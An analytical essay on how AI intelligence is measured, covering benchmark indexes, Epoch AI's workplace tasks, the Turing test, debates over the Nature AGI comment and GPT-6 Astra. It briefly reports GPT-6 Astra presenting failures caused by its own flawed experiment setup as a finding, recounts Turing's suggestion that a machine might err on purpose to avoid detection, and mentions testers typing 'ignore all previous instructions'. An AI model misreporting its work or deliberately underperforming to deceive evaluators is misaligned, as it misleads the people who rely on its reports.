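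The index's tests and their weights change often. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the largest weight, 20%, to an office-work test called GDPval-AA, but version 5 doesn't include it. A model's score can therefore change even if the model doesn't, and Sebastian Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, a page that collects the scores, lists the old and new versions separately. Regular changes are a reasonable response to saturation, but they make it hard to use the index to measure how much more intelligent models became over the year.

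### Does the index predict useful work?

An overall score can predict how well a model will do other work even if the score doesn't measure a real quantity. Epoch AI tested this by giving models some of its staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Its employees graded the results by the standard they apply to each other's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

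Hong, Burnham and Bye published the first results in October in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, as we might expect from their nearly equal ECI scores. In November Hong tested six models, including newer versions of these two. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were again roughly equal at the top of the ECI, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six met the employee standard on any task.

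Two pairs of models are far too few to show how well the index predicts work in general. It is also much harder to predict differences among the best than across a whole population. Height is a good guide to whether adults or small children would win a basketball game, but a poor guide to who is the best player on a professional team. The ECI could be reliable for comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026 and still fail to show which of this year's top two is better.

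Models that tie on the index may not be interchangeable, though, and either may rank high but still be unable to do the job. In the first round, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment and limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs couldn't return one. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had seen many examples of Epoch AI's graphics.

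Hong and colleagues stress that a task scored at 65% is still a failure, because an employer would reject or revise all work of that quality. An experiment with a serious mistake in its setup can be useless even if the graphs and writing are excellent. In that respect, success at the job depends more on the weakest part of the work than on the average of its parts, whereas an index that averages many benchmarks lets good results on some make up for bad results on others.

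### Profiles instead of totals

We can avoid choosing a formula by reporting each ability separately. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* partly does this, with separate indexes for fields such as law, healthcare and finance. Each index is still a weighted total, but a law firm can compare models without counting their physics scores.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, go much further. They use 18 scales for the demands that a question makes, such as quantitative reasoning, attention or knowledge of a subject. One question may require a lot of reasoning and hardly any attention. The level on a scale depends on how many people could meet the demand:

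level = −log_B(*p*)

Here *p* is the share of the world's population that would succeed, and B sets the size of the steps between levels. If B is 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in a thousand can do is at level 3. Romero and colleagues estimate B separately for each scale, so that a given level means the same thing on every scale. They found that, compared with people, current AI reaches higher levels in knowledge than in other abilities.

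Nobody has tested a representative sample of the whole world, so the researchers took results from existing tests, including two large international school surveys, and asked a language model to estimate how everyone else would do, given differences in age, schooling and so on. To check the method, they had the model predict a full sample's results from those of a smaller group within it. The errors were small with the best version of the method. But predicting the results of all of a test's takers from some of them is much easier than predicting how adults who never went to school would do from the results of pupils, so the levels for the world are less certain than this check suggests.

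A profile is more useful than a total for choosing a model for a particular job. A hospital that wants summaries of patients' records could work out what levels of comprehension and medical knowledge the work requires and look for a model that reaches both, without deciding how much either ability contributes to intelligence. A profile can also show that one model is more capable overall, if that model scores at least as high on every scale and higher on some. When each model is ahead on something, as A and B were, we still need weights to rank them.

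### Measuring generality

Dhar and colleagues would rather drop the word "intelligence" and measure generality instead. They distinguish the aim of building systems that do well at many tasks from the belief that a hidden property called intelligence makes this possible. We can test whether a robot plays handball, badminton and polo well without supposing that it has some amount of "athletic intelligence". This shows that we can evaluate systems without assuming a hidden property like g, though it isn't evidence that no such property exists.

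The simplest version of their measure is a model's average performance over all the tasks it might face. That average depends on how likely each task is, so the problem of choosing weights comes back under another name. It also hides where the failures are, since one model may fail only the hardest tasks while another fails easy ones unpredictably. Dhar and colleagues therefore also look at how success changes with difficulty:

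generality = 1 / S, where S² = ∫ (*h* − *h̄*)² ψ(*h*) d*h*

In this formula *h* is a task's difficulty, ψ(*h*) is the model's success rate at that difficulty, and *h̄* is the average difficulty of the tasks it succeeds at. S is large when the successes are spread over a wide range of difficulties. Three imaginary models show how it works:

| Model | What it solves | S | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
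| Steady | Every task up to difficulty 6 | 4.2 | 0.24 |
| Erratic | Half the tasks at every difficulty up to 12 | 8.5 | 0.12 |
| Weak | Every task up to difficulty 3 | 1.5 | 0.67 |

If there are equally many tasks at each difficulty, the steady and erratic models solve the same number. The steady one has twice the generality, which seems right, because we can rely on it for any task below a certain difficulty. But the weak model has the highest generality, even though the steady model can do everything the weak one can and more. A generality score is therefore informative only alongside a measure of how difficult a task the model can handle, and anyone who wants a single ranking has to decide how much weight to give each.

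## When a machine passes a test of intelligence, was the machine intelligent or the test wrong?

People once treated good chess as a sign of a powerful mind. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, chess suddenly mattered less in discussions of intelligence after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The same has happened with other tasks. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* repeats a joke attributed to the AI pioneer John McCarthy: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore."

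The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thinks that when a machine gains a skill that seemed uniquely human, people protect their special status by deciding that the skill was only mechanical.

Another explanation is that people learned that playing chess well is weaker evidence of intelligence than they had thought. They had only seen humans play it well, and a human champion can learn other things too. Deep Blue won without being able to learn draughts. Similarly, a bank that identifies customers by their signatures might switch to passports after someone builds a machine that copies signatures perfectly. It would switch because it had learned that signatures are weaker evidence than it thought, not because it had changed its mind about who its customers are.

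There is some evidence for Hofstadter's explanation. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes an experiment in which Monin and Santoro gave about 800 people an article on either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then asked them to rate how essential 20 traits are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to traits that machines seem to lack, such as personality and morality. But the experiment didn't ask about intelligence, and an objection to a test may be correct even if someone makes it out of pride.

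### What Turing proposed

The best-known test of machine intelligence began as a way to avoid defining "think". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" If the answer depended on how people normally use the word, an opinion poll could settle it, which Turing thought absurd, so he proposed a game instead. A man and a woman type answers to an interrogator in another room, and the man tries to pass for the woman. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version now called the Turing test, the interrogator questions a person and a machine and has to say which is the person.

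Typing hides the players' voices and appearance, and the interrogator can ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The sample answer to the sum comes after 30 seconds and is wrong by 100. The error may be deliberate, since Turing says later that a machine would have to make mistakes on purpose to avoid being identified by its perfect arithmetic.

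Turing accepted that a machine might think very differently from a person and so fail the test. This didn't trouble him, because a machine that passed would still answer his question. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes. He also expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

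### How GPT-4.5 passed

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 students and 158 online workers, who took turns as interrogators and witnesses. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. Over 1,023 games, the results were:

| System | How often interrogators took it for the human |
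|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, playing a character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

Interrogators did worse than the 50% expected from random guessing at telling a real person from GPT-4.5 playing a character. Turing's forecast required a machine to fool interrogators only 30% of the time. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 did so even without playing a character, and ELIZA came close, with 27% among the online workers. Few people would call ELIZA intelligent, so Turing's figure is a poor threshold for intelligence.

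The character was a shy 19-year-old who liked video games, used slang and usually replied in fewer than five words. The instructions also told the model that it didn't have "expansive world knowledge" and shouldn't pretend to. GPT-4.5 fooled interrogators twice as often with these instructions as without them. Jones and Bergen reply that adapting to different roles is part of these models' flexibility. That is reasonable, but GPT-4.5 did better partly by seeming to know less.

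Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of the reasons they gave that most often accompanied a correct choice was that the witness didn't know something. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system is, and that intelligence alone is no longer enough to pass it.

Ball reports in *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?* that almost all the speakers at a Royal Society meeting for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper considered the test pretty meaningless from the start, because people readily see minds in simple things. This seems too harsh, since interrogators identified the real person in 77% of the games against ELIZA, so a simple program usually didn't fool them. GPT-4.5 also had to seem more human than an actual person in the same game.

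### Three questions about an objection

When someone says that a pass doesn't count, three questions help to show whether they have found a fault in the test or are just moving the standard:

1. Did anyone raise the objection before the machine passed?
2. Would it also disqualify people?
3. Does it predict a failure that we can look for?

The usual objection to Deep Blue is that it could only play chess. Turing had already described this complaint in 1950, when he wrote that people see machines as useless for any purpose even slightly different from the one they were designed for. The objection doesn't apply to Kasparov, who could learn another game, and it predicts that Deep Blue would fail at draughts. People were therefore right to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence. The complaint that Deep Blue was "only calculating" is much weaker, because it doesn't predict that the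 machine will fail at anything.

Another old objection is that interrogators are easily fooled, as some users were in the 1960s when they mistook ELIZA for a person. If so, better questions should expose the machine. There is some support for this, since interrogators were right most often when they said something strange or typed commands such as "ignore all previous instructions". Passing five minutes of small talk is therefore weak evidence of intelligence, but a fault in the test doesn't show that GPT-4.5 lacked intelligence.

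The third question matters most. Clever Hans had already passed many tests when Pfungst suggested that the horse was reading faces. That could have looked like an excuse, but Pfungst showed he was right by hiding the questioner's face, which made the horse answer wrongly. The failure doesn't have to be a wrong answer. Block's lookup table would reply sensibly to everything, but anyone who opened it would find a list of stored replies.

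### The comment in *Nature*

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a comment in *Nature* that AI already has human-level general intelligence. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing test experiment.) They start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can. According to Johnson, who described the comment for the University of California, they require strong performance in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. They don't require perfection, mastery of every subject or a humanlike brain, because no person is perfect or has mastered everything, and the human brain may be only one way to be intelligent.

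They don't think any single test is decisive, so they sort the evidence into three levels. The first is ordinary conversation, as in the Turing test. The second is expert work, such as winning a gold medal at an olympiad or solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They argue that the best language models have reached the first two levels, and that we call people intelligent on much weaker evidence.

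Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes several of their replies to objections. Each objection also suggests a failure to look for:

| Objection | Reply in the comment | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| AI has no body | An alien that we knew only by radio could be intelligent, and Stephen Hawking's disability didn't reduce his intelligence | Mistakes about space and objects that a child wouldn't make |
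| It has no goals of its own | Neither does an oracle that answers only when someone asks | Long projects that stall without a person to direct them |
| It needs far more data than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year | Slow learning of unfamiliar tasks |
| It confidently makes things up | People have false memories and biases too | Errors that it can't anticipate |

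The reply about bodies has two weaknesses. The philosopher Daniel Story points out on Daily Nous that the comment defines general intelligence by what people can do, then calls it biased to include the physical things they do. Will Conner adds that Hawking did have a body, and that people who consider a body necessary usually mean that an intelligent thing must respond to feedback from its surroundings. A robot or a program that controls a computer could do that without a humanlike body.

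One commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) describes a failure of this sort, which occurred when the statistician Gary Smith asked language models to draw a possum and label its body parts. The models drew the possum well, but a label such as "ear" might point to a foot. Another commenter expected engineers to fix this within one to three years. If they do, anyone who thinks a body is essential will need to predict a different failure.

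The reply about learning confuses skill with speed of learning. The slow-learning and fast-learning chess masters are equally good at chess, but if both took up a new game, we would expect the fast learner to be ahead after a week. As the objection predicted, leading models could hardly play the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 a month after the comment appeared, but by September GPT-6 Astra was playing them very well. Anyone who still makes the objection has to show that practice on similar games explains the improvement, or find other tasks that models learn slowly.

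People also make things up, so confident errors alone can't disqualify a machine. A commenter on Daily Nous makes a better objection, arguing that a philosophy professor can say roughly which of their answers are likely to be wrong, while a language model's mistakes are completely unpredictable. Researchers can test this by giving people and models the same questions, asking them to rate their confidence in each answer, and checking whether the less confident answers are wrong more often.

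### Objections that no test could settle

Some critics reject any argument from behaviour to intelligence. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, uses the example of a lookup table to argue on Daily Nous that good answers are never enough. In a grocery shop we can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but we should be more careful if we know that someone has been making convincing imitations. Similarly, he argues, we aren't biased if we demand more evidence from a machine than from a person, because we know that people have human brains. That is right, but it only means that a machine's answers are weaker evidence, which we can add to by studying how the machine produces them.

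Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that knowing how language models work is a reason to deny that they are intelligent. Engineers designed them to predict the next piece of text, and Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain their behaviour without mentioning intelligence. But if neuroscientists one day explained how the brain produces every word a person says, we wouldn't conclude that people had never been intelligent. Vannacci could reply that we got the idea of intelligence from people, but then the argument would depend on where the idea came from, not on whether we can explain the behaviour.

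The philosopher Edward Feser fairly objects in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026) that the comment's definition is circular if "cognitive" tasks are those that require intelligence. He also argues that AI only simulates intelligence, as a stage magician only simulates magic, because computers respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning. On this view, fixing a model's mistakes just makes the simulation more convincing.

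John Searle made a similar argument decades ago, so Feser's isn't an excuse invented after machines passed the tests. But no success by a computer could count against it. It might also imply that people aren't intelligent, because brain cells respond to physical signals too. Feser therefore needs a further argument that people grasp meaning in a way that computers can't. He may be right about meaning, but we can't settle that with a better benchmark.

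### Moving the standard down

People can also lower a standard to let a machine pass. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuse the *Nature* comment of doing this. They say that "artificial general intelligence" originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that the comment replaces this with success on benchmarks. The philosophy blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that makes people think of robots like C-3PO. It describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of abilities, so the answer to the comment's question may be yes in one sense and no in another.

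Quattrociocchi and colleagues do predict failures. They say that language models lack lasting goals, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set tasks and correct mistakes. They also say the models' solutions to open mathematical problems are mostly quick recombinations of known techniques. But by November models could finish some software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, which is evidence against their claim about long tasks. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that month also makes their claim about mathematics harder to defend, though a mathematician guided the work. Their claim about lasting goals still seems right, since models mostly work on what people give them.

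### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" and personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

Declaring AGI once had legal consequences. An agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025 required a panel of experts to verify any such declaration, according to Scientific American. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), who quotes the exchange in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

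We can still compare Astra with definitions that people published before its release. Franzen (2026), in *Welcome to the AGI era*, quotes the one in OpenAI's own charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A scheme by Morris and colleagues instead divides AGI into levels. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) reports that they placed language models at the "Emerging" level and thought no system had yet reached the next one, "Competent", which means doing at least as well as a typical skilled adult on a wide range of mental tasks. And Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, wants the full range of human cognitive abilities without strange gaps between them, as Bauschard (2026) explains in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*

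| Definition | Did GPT-6 Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| The *Nature* comment: expert ability in many areas | Yes. The comment's authors thought earlier models already did |
| Morris and colleagues: "Competent" AGI | Arguably. It beat most skilled adults at mathematics and physics, but not at everything |
| Chollet: efficient learning of new skills | Largely, for unfamiliar games, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how much it had practised. Chollet's measure has no threshold for AGI |
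| Hendrycks and colleagues: an educated adult's range of abilities | Probably not. The definition includes storing long-term memories, and the model's weights don't change as it works |
| OpenAI's charter: better than people at most valuable work | No. It averaged 65% on Epoch AI's office tasks, below the standard for employees, and much paid work is physical |
| Hassabis: all human cognitive abilities, without gaps | No. It solved research problems in physics but also mistook a fault in its own experiment for a discovery |

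Astra therefore did best on definitions based on how well a system solves problems or learns games, and worst on those that require reliable work or lasting memory. It did not meet OpenAI's own definition. Bauschard calls it "Proto-AGI" and points out that a claim about an era is hard to prove wrong. Brockman's remark fails the third question much as Feser's argument does, because Brockman didn't name any result that would show the era hadn't begun.

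### A test set in advance

Hassabis has proposed a test that would be harder to reinterpret afterwards. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. Bauschard gives the cutoff as 1910. The difference matters because in 1911 Einstein published a calculation of how much the Sun's gravity bends starlight, which would be a valuable clue even though his answer was only about half the correct one.

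The test has a clear standard of success. Astronomers already knew that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). General relativity accounts for this without adjustment. It also predicts that starlight passing near the Sun bends by about 1.7 arcseconds, which nobody had measured in 1911. A system that arrived at the theory and both numbers would have done much more than repeat its training data.

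Three precautions would be necessary:

- **Clean data.** A modern introduction to an old physics book could give the theory away, so developers would have to remove everything written after the cut-off date.
- **Neutral instructions.** Asking for a theory in which gravity curves space and time would supply Einstein's central idea.
- **One final answer.** If the system produced a million theories and physicists picked out the one they recognized, the physicists would be doing part of the work. The system would have to choose the theory itself.

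A pass under these conditions would be strong evidence that a machine can make a revolutionary discovery, but a failure would show much less. There is far less text from before 1911 than developers now use for training, so the system might have too little to learn from. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find general relativity, despite having human-level intelligence. Failing the next ARC test, ARC-AGI-4, would also show little if the test requires inventing new concepts and research programmes, which Mike Knoop of ARC Prize considers the main remaining gap, because most people never do that either.
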